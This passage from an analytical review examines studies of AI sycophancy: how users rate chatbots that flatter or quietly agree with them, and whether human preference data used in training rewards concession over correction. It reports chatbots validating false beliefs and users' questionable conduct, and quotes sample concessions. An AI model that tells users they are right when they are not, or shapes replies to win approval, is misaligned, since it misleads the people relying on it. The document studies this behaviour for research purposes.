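Some of the written comments fit this explanation. Of the roughly 56 participants who talked to the chatbot that both adapted and praised, 26 complained that it was too agreeable. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people stop taking seriously. A participant who talked to the neutral, adaptive chatbot noticed that it agreed with him, but wrongly thought this was because "I was making good points" and not because of its programming. However, some people who were praised also missed the agreement. A 69-year-old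 man found the adaptive, complimentary chatbot warm and personable, and thought it had "pleasantly countered" his statements, although its instructions were to support them.

### Praise also wins trust

The same experiment also suggests that flattery can raise trust indirectly. The complimentary tone increased social presence, the sense of dealing with someone rather than something, from 3.56 to 4.10 (p = .01). People who felt more social presence trusted the chatbot more. Sun and Wang estimate that, by increasing social presence, praise raised cognitive trust (how reliable, informed and expert the chatbot seemed) by 0.16 points, affective trust by 0.27, and the intention to use it again by 0.17.

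Participants felt less psychological reactance, the irritation and fault-finding that people show when they feel pushed, when the chatbot adapted to agree with them (2.09, against 2.75 for the balanced chatbots). The chatbot's tone made no significant difference. Lower reactance was associated with higher cognitive trust and a greater intention to use the chatbot again, but not with higher affective trust.

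Sun and Wang's summary says that neutral chatbots gain trust by adapting and complimentary ones lose it. This conclusion is narrower than it sounds and depends on the effect through authenticity. The effect of adapting on cognitive trust through authenticity was 0.16 points lower in the complimentary tone than in the neutral one. That figure reflects the whole interaction between adapting and tone, which was 0.86 points in authenticity. The difference between the two adapting chatbots accounts for 0.54 of those points. If the 0.16 is divided in the same proportion, praise would lower trust in an adapting chatbot by about 0.10 points through authenticity, less than the 0.16 points it adds through social presence.

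This sum is not in the paper, and it is crude because the estimates come from separate statistical models and have wide margins of error. Participants also rated authenticity, social presence and trust in one questionnaire, so the causal order in the models is an assumption. Still, these numbers give no good reason to think that people trusted the quiet, agreeable chatbot more overall than the effusive one. They may have found it more sincere but liked it less.

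### How far the result carries

Sun and Wang chose self-driving cars because opinion on them was evenly divided. In a pretest, 45% of people were positive, 40% negative and 15% neutral. That makes for a clean experiment on opinions, but an opinion about self-driving cars is not a mistake in the way that the claim about church windows is. A chatbot that argues one side of an open question may serve users badly without saying anything false, so participants who found it authentic may not have overlooked an error.

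The difference in tone was also weak. Participants rated how encouraging, warm, friendly, complimentary and polite the chatbot was, and the complimentary versions averaged 4.97, against 4.81 for the neutral ones. (The published standard errors, 0.11 for each average, are hard to reconcile with the reported p-value of .012.) An earlier pretest had found a larger gap, 5.22 against 4.52. The neutral chatbots were probably not very cold, and a scale that includes politeness is an imprecise measure of praise. Still, participants reported more social presence with the complimentary versions, so they were responding to some difference between the two.

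It is less clear what they were responding to. The neutral instructions required a formal, professional style as well as no praise, and Sun and Wang acknowledge that formality might explain some of the effect. The complimentary instructions also included some agreement, since they suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!" The balanced, complimentary chatbot could therefore tell people they were right and then list the arguments against them, while the adaptive, complimentary chatbot expressed its agreement twice. Part of the damage to authenticity may come from repeated agreement rather than from compliments.

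Attitudes towards self-driving cars did not change significantly overall. In an exploratory count, 72.9% of people who talked to the neutral, adaptive chatbot kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 67.9% for the complimentary, adaptive one. This is weak evidence that quiet agreement is more persuasive, because the count includes people whose views did not change, and the average shift was no larger with the adaptive chatbots than with the balanced ones.

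*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) provides a partial check. Participants talked to a chatbot before a discussion with other people. Average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's opinion, and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The first two scored significantly higher than the third. But the reinforcing chatbot had no advantage over the balanced one, which is the comparison that Sun and Wang made. Developers who want raters to stop rewarding concession may do better with a tactful "it depends" than with a flat contradiction, at least on questions where that answer is true.

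Each participant in Sun and Wang's experiment talked to one chatbot and rated it without comparing it to another. Agreement may seem like an honest verdict to a reader who sees only one reply, but it may look different beside a reply that explains the other side. Training on preference pairs uses side-by-side comparisons, and authenticity scores from separate conversations are an unreliable guide to how people would judge those.

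### Where support starts to look excessive

In a larger study, *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) varied how strongly an AI validated the person it was advising. They showed people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, together with the AI's advice to the person involved. The advice came in five levels, which they call critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. After screening, they had 501 valid responses about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work.

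Participants rated each reply on six statements, including that the AI was siding with them just to please them and that it would have agreed even if they were clearly in the wrong. Perceived sycophancy increased with the level, especially between affirmative and sycophantic replies. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, but fell when the replies became sycophantic.

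Four language models rated the same replies and put the levels in the same order as the human participants did, although they used the scale differently.

This seems to support the view that raters penalize flattery. It is weaker evidence on whether they miss quiet agreement, because the replies that agree more are also warmer. A neutral reply is impersonal and takes no side. An affirmative reply is mildly warm and supports the user up to a point. A sycophantic reply is full of praise and takes the user's side outright. People could have reacted to the praise, the partisanship, or both. The quiet-concession hypothesis is about replies that endorse the user completely in a flat tone, and the design doesn't include one.

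The rating scale also combines praise and agreement. One of its six statements is that the AI's praise felt "performative or exaggerated", and another is that the response aligned with the participant's point of view. Answers to the six statements were correlated closely enough for Yu and Rau to treat them as a single measure. This is unsurprising, because every increase in praise in these materials came with an increase in agreement. A reply that agreed without praising might have drawn different answers to the two statements.

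The point at which support became excessive also depended on the type of conflict. The fall in trust and competence was most visible in conflicts about work and tasks. Perceived warmth usually peaked at the affirmative level, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the most effusive replies. Someone who has fallen out with a sister may want support more than analysis. Raters' tolerance for flattery could therefore depend on the kind of prompt, and a reward model trained mostly on coding questions might score praise lower than one trained on personal advice.

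### Agreement that people see and do not mind

People notice agreement easily if someone asks them about it. Across three studies in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rated its behaviour. The researchers began with 30 statements drawn from dictionaries and earlier work, and kept eight that fell into three groups. Uncritical agreement covers supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning or disagreeing with it. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please, and trying to get into someone's good graces. Excitement covers enthusiasm about the conversation. Participants did not have to decide what counts as sycophancy, so the groups show which impressions go together, not how ordinary people would define the word.

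In the second study, one chatbot agreed with and flattered people, and another challenged them. On a five-point scale, readers rated the sycophantic chatbot 4.46 for uncritical agreement and the other 2.70. For obsequiousness, the ratings were 3.82 and 2.17. The gap was slightly larger for agreement, and more clearly so relative to the spread in people's ratings (2.17 standard deviations, against 1.85 for obsequiousness). A third study with different conversations found the same order. If "noticing" means registering that a chatbot takes the user's side, people notice agreement at least as readily as praise.

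People don't seem to think less of a chatbot for agreeing with them uncritically. In the second and third studies, uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−.01 and .02) or with the perceived quality of the information (−.08 and 0). Obsequiousness correlated with lower trust (−.26 and −.34) and lower perceived information quality (−.27 and −.33), while excitement correlated with higher trust (.24 and .25).

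The near-zero correlation between agreement and trust probably hides something, because people who saw more agreement also tended to see more obsequiousness. The correlation between those two was .61 in the second study and .49 in the third. A partial correlation estimates how agreement relates to trust among people who perceived equal amounts of obsequiousness. Writing *A* for agreement, *T* for trust and *O* for obsequiousness, the formula is

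$$r_{AT\cdot O}=\frac{r_{AT}-r_{AO}\,r_{OT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AO}^2)(1-r_{OT}^2)}}$$

For the second study this gives

$$\frac{-0.01-(0.61)(-0.26)}{\sqrt{(1-0.61^2)(1-0.26^2)}}\approx 0.19$$

and for the third about 0.23. The researchers do not report this calculation, but it follows from their published correlations, and controlling for excitement as well leaves the relationship positive. At a given level of perceived fawning, people who saw more agreement trusted the chatbot more. The corresponding figures for obsequiousness at a given level of agreement are about −0.32 and −0.40.

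This result is the closest in these studies to the ranking that the first hypothesis predicts, in which agreement does no harm by itself and may help, while fawning hurts. But nobody varied agreement and flattery separately. The same instructions produced both, and the correlations are between readers' impressions, either of which could influence the other. For example, someone who already trusts a chatbot may be less inclined to call it a flatterer.

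The conversations also covered moral and personal matters, where supporting the user may be reasonable. The statements measure whether the chatbot supported a viewpoint, not whether the viewpoint deserved support. A reader can give the neutral-toned concession about the windows the highest score for agreement without knowing that glass does not flow.

Sun and Wang used authenticity to measure how people perceive sycophancy, which is another reason to be careful when combining their results with these. In the first study behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, questions about whether the chatbot seemed sincere and natural related inconsistently to the other statements, and the researchers dropped them. People may find a chatbot both sycophantic and sincere, or neither. If so, an authenticity score does not measure how likely a rater is to notice sycophancy.

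### When the user is wrong

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested people on questions with better and worse answers. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions. One was instructed to affirm the student's beliefs, even if they were flawed, and never to correct them. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected flawed beliefs. The students were not told about this difference. Before they began, they had to write down their own theories of what was wrong with the models, which gave the sycophantic chatbot plenty to agree with.

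Students using the corrective chatbot closed on average 49% of the gap between the faulty model's performance and a repaired model's, compared with 5% for the sycophantic chatbot, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In interviews afterwards, seven students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable or offering fewer alternatives. Five noticed other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none.

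Several students explained the difference away. One who did badly with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions, and another thought it offered no alternatives because they had not asked for any. Neither the students' experience with chatbots nor their knowledge of the field predicted who would notice.

Knowing about the problem did not help much either. Twelve students recalled everyday chatbots giving inconsistent answers to agree with them, but by the participant numbers in the paper, only four of them had described a sycophancy-related difference between the two chatbots in the experiment. Three students said they associate an upbeat, agreeable tone with unreliable answers, but none of them was among the seven who spotted the sycophantic chatbot. People may not accurately report what puts them on guard.

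The sycophantic chatbot's agreement was not quiet, so this result does not prove that quiet agreement goes unnoticed. Bo and colleagues meant to vary agreement but not flattery, and both chatbots were friendly. The sycophantic one had instructions to begin every response by fully affirming the student, and a sample reply opens by calling the student's insight well-founded. The corrective one could begin with "Great idea" before explaining the mistake. An automated sentiment check also found that their tones still differed when students held misconceptions. The experiment is closer to comparing praise followed by agreement with praise followed by correction, and it did not test either response in a plain tone.

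This result counts against the first hypothesis, at least the version in which a compliment alerts raters to errors. The invented example in the previous section required raters to catch the error in a flattering concession 80% of the time, but only 29% of these students recognised a chatbot that affirmed them at every turn. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the students were describing a difference between two chatbots in an interview, not catching an error in one reply. Still, an openly approving manner does not guarantee that people will look harder at the content.

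The equal ratings don't rule out a small difference, because Bo and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized one and could have missed anything smaller. Students did give the corrective chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas, and thought their models had improved more with it. But they didn't attribute the difference to the other chatbot's agreement, or rate the agreeable chatbot as less reliable. One student, who was sure that a model was not overfitting (memorizing its training data instead of learning a general pattern), ignored the corrective chatbot's advice and later rated its reliability as low because it had insisted on the point.

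Each chatbot helped with a different task, so these students never saw a reply that went along with a mistake beside one that corrected it. A rater comparing two replies to the same prompt can see both. That rater would at least know that the replies contradict each other, and would have a reason to find out which was right. Only raters' choices can show whether they use that opportunity or simply pick the answer that agrees with the user.

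## Does agreement win approval without flattery?

Preference training depends on how highly people rate a reply, whether or not they recognise it as sycophantic. Testing whether agreement alone earns approval requires comparing replies that take different sides in the same tone.

### Taking the user's side in a plain voice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first, 804 people imagined that they had written a post on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose four posts in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man tells his parents and siblings at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's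 wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, cries for the rest of the holiday.

Each participant read one reply, which said either that the author was in the wrong or that he was not. Half the replies were plain and impersonal, and the other half were chatty, like a message from a close friend. Participants then rated the reply's quality and how likely they would be to use the AI again for similar questions, both from 1 to 7. They also rated, from 0 to 7, how capable and dependable the AI seemed (performance trust) and how honest, considerate and well-meaning it seemed (moral trust).

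*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports the regression coefficients for this experiment. Adding them gives the average rating of each kind of reply, shown here in points above the plain criticism.

| | Quality | Would use again | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain endorsement | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
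| Warm endorsement | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Warm criticism | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Plain criticism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement won approval even without a warm tone. The plain endorsement scored 0.64 points higher on quality than the plain criticism, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.97. In the second experiment, another 801 people read only the plain replies, which the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. The endorsements scored 0.90 points higher than the criticisms on quality and 0.96 points higher on willingness to return.

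The plain endorsement also comes first in every column, as the quiet-concession hypothesis predicts. But its lead over the warm endorsement is uncertain. On quality the difference is 0.16 points, or about one standard error. Even the largest difference, 0.34 points on willingness to return, is only about 1.7 standard errors. The pattern does resemble Sun and Wang's authenticity scores, in which praise hurt only the chatbot that adapted to the user. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues find a significant interaction between tone and endorsement for willingness to return and for moral trust. In the journal version, only the one for moral trust survives correction for multiple tests. (The journal prints it as −0.57, which is the earlier version's figure for willingness to return, so one of the two may contain a slip.)

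Warm criticism can make concession rarer if it outscores every other kind of reply, as in the invented example earlier. Here, however, it scored 0.38 points below the plain endorsement on quality (about 2.2 standard errors) and 0.60 points below it on willingness to return. Warmth did narrow the quality gap. Among the chatty replies, endorsement added only 0.22 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

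### How plain, and how fair, were the replies?

The plain endorsement also contains praise, since it describes the man as thoughtful and says he handled the situation as cautiously as possible. Praise is hard to avoid in advice about someone's conduct, because telling people they did nothing wrong is already a kind of compliment. The chatty version adds "Hey there" and a friend's sympathy more than it adds praise. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that agreement can win approval without warmth, but weaker evidence that it can do so without praise, as none of its replies was as dry as the concession about church windows.

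The plain criticism was harsh. It said that the man's actions were "poorly thought out" and that such insensitivity is probably why his sister-in-law does not feel close to his family. This is unkind and also mistaken, because the post says she is not close to her own family. The chatty version leaves out this remark and adds that the man probably did not mean to upset anyone. Participants who gave the plain criticism a low mark for quality may have done so because of these faults, rather than because they wanted to hear that they were right.

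In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was told to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Both were told to be polite, respectful and empathic, to keep the tone more even. The approving version scored 0.46 points higher on quality, 0.43 on performance trust, 0.45 on moral trust and 0.61 on willingness to return.

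A different problem with that comparison is that neither chatbot's verdict depended on the facts. The critical one had to condemn people whatever they told it, even though the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. People may have preferred unconditional approval to unconditional blame, but they might have liked an honest assessment even more.

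Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three experiments included a balanced reply, and add that people often took "neutral" responses as implicit approval. If that is common, a model could earn some of the reward for agreement just by not objecting, which would be a quieter form of concession than any they tested.

### Did people think the agreeable replies were objective?

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a news article about the research, reports that participants called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs objective at the same rate. It concludes that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable.

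There is little published evidence for this. The second experiment measured perceived objectivity, but the main journal article does not give separate scores for the two kinds of reply. The 2025 version by Cheng and colleagues reports an analysis of participants' own written comments about the AI. GPT-4o found mentions of the AI being objective, fair or unbiased in 7% of comments on sycophantic replies and 8% of comments on the others. The researchers call this a limited exploratory analysis. More than nine in ten participants did not mention objectivity, so the similar rates are weak evidence of whether they noticed the agreement.

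Better evidence comes from political conversations. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which chatbots either validated or challenged people's views on subjects such as gun control. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. They may still have noticed the agreement, since someone who is sure of being right could regard it as a sign of the chatbot's good judgment.

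Stanford University suggests that people may miss sycophancy because models rarely tell users directly that they are right, and instead use seemingly neutral, academic language. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This is a good example of quiet concession by a deployed model, but it does not explain the ratings for the pregnancy announcement, because both endorsements of the man told him directly that he was not in the wrong.

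The replies also changed the standard by which people judged them. Participants who read a plain endorsement rated their own conduct 2.07 points closer to right, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a plain criticism. Tone made almost no difference to this effect. People who had read an endorsement were therefore more inclined to believe it by the time they rated it. Something similar could happen with the church windows, since a reader who is convinced by the concession that glass flows has no reason to mark the reply down.

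### When a model is already agreeable

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people give higher ratings to a chatbot that is more sycophantic than usual. They compared a default version of GPT-5.4-mini, which had no special instructions, with three versions that had different standing instructions. The accuracy-first version, which they call "objective", was told to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic version was told to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic version was told to agree even when it had doubts, and never to tell users they were wrong.

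The researchers first ran standard tests without human participants. In the most demanding one, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for an incorrect answer, and the researchers recorded whether the model's final answer was correct. On a separate test without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the instructions had little effect on the model's general knowledge.

In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. The questions were whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They then rated, on five-point scales, how respectfully the AI had treated their viewpoint and how satisfied they were with the conversation. The last two columns below show the adjusted differences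 from the default. The figures for the sycophantic versions are calculated from the published comparisons.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Replies that validate the user | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 50.1% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Default | 59.6% | 78.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 94.3% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 94.3% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

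The accuracy-first version also scored 0.52 points below the default on trust in its information and reasoning. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default on respect, satisfaction or trust.

The accuracy figures come from factual questions that the participants never saw, while the ratings come from debates with no agreed answer. People who rated the hard-sycophantic version may never have seen it abandon a true claim, so their ratings don't show that they were happy with a chatbot that was right only 8.7% of the time. The two sets of results do show that the instructions that made the model most resistant to false claims also made it less popular in conversation.

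In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails each, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Naveed and Fain report no approval ratings for this task, so the results cannot show whether the same gap appears in practical work. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI grader found that the emails improved with all four versions, with no significant difference in final quality. Rewarding a model for the quality of the finished email, instead of for user approval, would therefore have done little to make it more candid on this task. The emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants described their English as advanced.

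### Enough agreement, or the wrong tone?

Approval may level off once a chatbot is agreeable enough, because more support may add nothing if most users already feel supported. The default version already validated users in 78% of its replies on tests of social sycophancy, and this level of agreeableness seems to be normal. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 widely used models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

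The rating scale alone could also produce a plateau. The default version averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, which leaves little room for a higher score. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed a gain of a tenth or two of a point. All the comparisons start from a default that is already warm, so they cannot show whether some praise is better than none. Validation does seem to win some approval in other settings. According to PsyPost, validation made people enjoy the sycophantic political chatbots, while one-sided facts changed their attitudes. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* also found a consistent link between how sycophantic and how empathetic people thought a chatbot was.

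The other explanation is that people disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed with them. Its instructions told it not to soften corrections so much that they became unclear, to point out flaws without being asked, skip unnecessary praise and be brief. They also told it to be respectful, but its largest deficit was on respect. That is consistent with people objecting to its tone, although people can also feel disrespected when someone politely contradicts their politics. The disagreement also had some effect on participants' views. They became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default.

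Naveed and Fain say their design cannot separate these explanations, because the same instructions changed both agreement and tone. It would help to test a warm version that holds its position and a dry one that gives in. Tone would be the main problem if the warm version matched the default, while a match from the dry version would mean that people reward agreement even without friendliness.

The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives a rough answer, though it used verdicts on people's conduct rather than policy arguments. Plain criticism scored 0.64 points lower on quality than plain endorsement, and making the criticism friendlier recovered 0.26 points, or about two-fifths of the gap. It recovered about two-thirds of the gap in moral trust but only slightly more than a quarter of the gap in willingness to return. These fractions are imprecise, and part of the improvement probably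 came from removing the unfair remark about the sister-in-law. Still, people seem to object to both the harsh tone and the disagreement itself, so a friendlier correction would probably win back only some of the approval.

### What training would do with these preferences

Suppose raters score quiet and effusive concessions equally, and score corrections lower. Training on these ratings would make both kinds of concession more common and corrections less common. The ratio of quiet to effusive concessions would not change, because replies with equal scores keep their starting ratio. Such ratings would support the third hypothesis, that people reward agreement in either tone.

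The effect could be large even though the differences in ratings look small. The confidence interval for quality in the first experiment implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, a randomly chosen rating of the plain endorsement would be higher than one of the plain criticism about 60% of the time. If we treat that as a preference between two replies, it matches the earlier example, in which a training pressure of 5 multiplied the ratio of concessions to corrections by about eight. For the warm replies, the figures are 54% and about two. This is only an illustration, because different people rated the two replies and nobody chose between them. The choices recorded in training datasets are a more direct test.

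A plateau in approval would also give developers a stronger incentive to reduce flattery than agreement. They could remove surplus compliments from an agreeable model without lowering its ratings, but teaching it to disagree would lower them. A developer who relied on user ratings to check the result could easily remove the compliments and leave the model just as agreeable.

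## What do existing human comparisons reward?

The best-known evidence that raters favour agreement dates from October 2023. According to Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), a summary of research at the company, a reply was more likely to win a comparison if it matched the user's views. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, give the details. They sampled 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the rater's choice:

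$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply *A* shows more of feature *i*, −1 if reply *B* does, and 0 if they show it equally, and $\alpha_i$ is the size of the feature's effect. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same dataset.

No single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points from 50%. Matching the user's beliefs had the largest estimated effect, though in some other versions of the analysis it was only among the largest. A six-point shift can still matter, because 56% means odds of 1.27, which a training pressure of 5 would turn into a factor of about 3.3.

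The regression included friendliness, politeness and empathy as separate features, so its estimate for matching beliefs compares replies that are alike in those respects. This seems to show that agreement wins votes even in a plain tone. But because the regression adds the effects together, it assumes that agreement is worth as much in a gushing reply as in a dry one, which is the point in dispute. It also had no feature for praise.

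Adding the effects also leaves out whether the user was right. Raters favoured truthful replies too, all else equal. In the church-windows example, raters would favour the concession for matching the user's belief but the correction for being true, so the concession's net advantage would be smaller than six points and might not exist.

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs directly, using 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. The researchers had picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts so that it would be as convincing as possible. Their printed example of an endorsement contains the claims that the sun looks yellow from space and that NASA's cameras have filters that make it look white. It contains no compliment, so it is a neutral-toned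 concession. People usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This result poorly supports the idea that quiet concession generally beats plain correction, but it fits the idea that concession does better when raters cannot judge the claim.

### Measuring agreement when the user may be right

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that later papers often repeated the preference-data explanation without testing it further. In the most detailed test so far, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), a group at Meta, sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

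The datasets record different kinds of choice. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users vote between two replies, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose one of four replies, and the researchers split each choice into pairs.

An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid (refuted by evidence), unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable (such as a private experience). It then sorted the reply into one of seven types, which form a scale of agreeability from 0 to 6. The examples below apply the scale to the church windows and do not come from the paper.

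| Score | Type | What the reply might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge | State that glass does not flow and explain the real cause |
| 1 | Soft challenge | Suggest that the user may want to reconsider, since the evidence points elsewhere |
| 2 | Clarifying questions | Ask where the user read about it |
| 3 | Neutral | Acknowledge the question without taking a position |
| 4 | Omission | Help with the talk and leave the error unmentioned |
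| 5 | Implicit validation | Draft a sentence for the talk that assumes the glass has flowed |
| 6 | Explicit validation | Answer "Yes" and explain how the glass flows |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarize each dataset with a win–loss margin. Writing $s^+$ for the score of the chosen reply and $s^-$ for that of the reply it beat, the margin is

$$P(s^+>s^-)-P(s^+<s^-)$$

The margin was largest in HH-RLHF, at +10.6%, followed by Chatbot Arena at +8.6% and Community Alignment at only +1.5%. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, at 39.6%, 51.8% and 69.8% of comparisons respectively. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% is close to the regression's 56%, but it is not adjusted for the replies' other qualities. In Chatbot Arena especially, a better model might win votes for its knowledge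 and also agree more often with users who are right.

Two other LLM judges also found positive margins in all three datasets. However, any two of the judges gave the same verdict (that one reply was more agreeable, or that the two tied) on only 54% to 61% of pairs. The direction of the overall result is therefore more trustworthy than the verdict on any particular pair.

### True claims and false ones

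A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. This selection shows that much of the margin in these datasets comes from such cases.

| Kind of conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid claim, user resists feedback | +19.3% | +21.8% | +8.6% |
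| Contested moral claim | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claim | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Invalid claim, user welcomes feedback | +6.7% | −3.5% | +4.1% |
| Unsupported claim, user welcomes feedback | +9.3% | +13.8% | −2.0% |

The most worrying result is from Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreeable replies to invalid moral claims by 23.4%. They favoured agreeable replies to contested moral claims by almost as much, so they may like support on moral questions whatever the merits of the claim. But when the user was mistaken and welcomed feedback, they favoured the less agreeable reply by 3.5%. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to invalid moral claims.

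The margins for these smaller categories call for some caution. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report margins for any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100, a margin such as +23.4% would be uncertain by about 13 points either way. Conversations in Chatbot Arena contained 2.5 claims on average. The researchers labelled each conversation by its least valid claim and could count it under several subjects, so the false claim in a "moral" conversation may not have been about morality.

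Raters can produce a positive margin on a false claim without rewarding a concession. If they prefer a gentle correction to a blunt one, the gentle one scores 1 and the blunt one 0, so the margin rises even though both replies are truthful. The table therefore probably reflects a preference for tact as well as for concession.

A second measure avoids this problem. The judge flagged a reply for inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In Chatbot Arena, the judge flagged only the chosen reply in 10.9% of comparisons and only the rejected reply in 8.8%. The corresponding figures were 8.8% and 6.4% in HH-RLHF, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider these differences, of about two percentage points or less, slight.

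The overall differences look small mainly because in at least 80% of comparisons both replies were flagged as conceding inappropriately or neither was, and such pairs can't show whether raters prefer concession. When exactly one reply conceded inappropriately, raters chose it 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. These are the mixed pairs in the bias statistic of Shapira and colleagues. If the odds of raters choosing the conceding reply were equal to the dataset's average in every mixed pair, a training pressure of 5 would multiply the odds of inappropriate agreement by about 2.9 with Chatbot Arena's preferences, 4.9 with HH-RLHF's and 1.1 with Community Alignment's. Training on either of the first two datasets could therefore still make a model more likely to concede, despite the small overall difference.

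The judge's mistakes affect this calculation. On 299 test items, the judge flagged every reply that at least two of three human annotators considered inappropriate agreement, but it also flagged 24 others. Random errors of this kind would make the preference look weaker than it is. If the wrongly flagged replies were mostly tactful ones that people liked, the errors would instead make the preference look stronger.

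Raters reacted more clearly to the opposite fault, strongly challenging a valid claim. When only one of the two replies did this, raters chose it 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. Raters therefore punished unjustified correction more than they rewarded unjustified agreement. A reward model could still learn from these choices to avoid all disagreement, since that also avoids correcting people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern, that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a general association between agreement and reward.

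The church-windows mistake is an invalid factual claim. The paper reports that American annotators in Community Alignment preferred the more agreeable reply by 10.1 points when a factual claim was invalid, compared with 3.4 points when it was valid. The first figure is based on 375 comparisons from about 125 four-way choices, so it could easily be several points off. Still, it suggests that annotators can favour agreement with factual errors even when a dataset's overall margin is near zero.

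### The missing breakdown by style

The seven reply types separate open agreement, implied agreement and silence, so the grades behind these margins could show which raters prefer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not publish that comparison. Their appendices divide the preference results by validity, subject and the user's openness to feedback, but not by reply type.

In one example from their guidelines for the judge, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. The reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science complex and still debated, without saying that scientists overwhelmingly reject the link. The researchers class this as implicit agreement. The reply never endorses the claim, and it sounds more balanced than a "yes" would. If raters penalise open endorsement of a false claim but not this kind of hedging, implicit validation should beat the same corrections more often than explicit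 validation does.

Even a full breakdown would not settle the question about flattery, because the scale distinguishes implied from open agreement but not a plain tone from a gushing one. Both concessions about the windows include a "Yes", so both would count as explicit validation, with or without the compliment. By design, supportive language alone does not count as inappropriate agreement.

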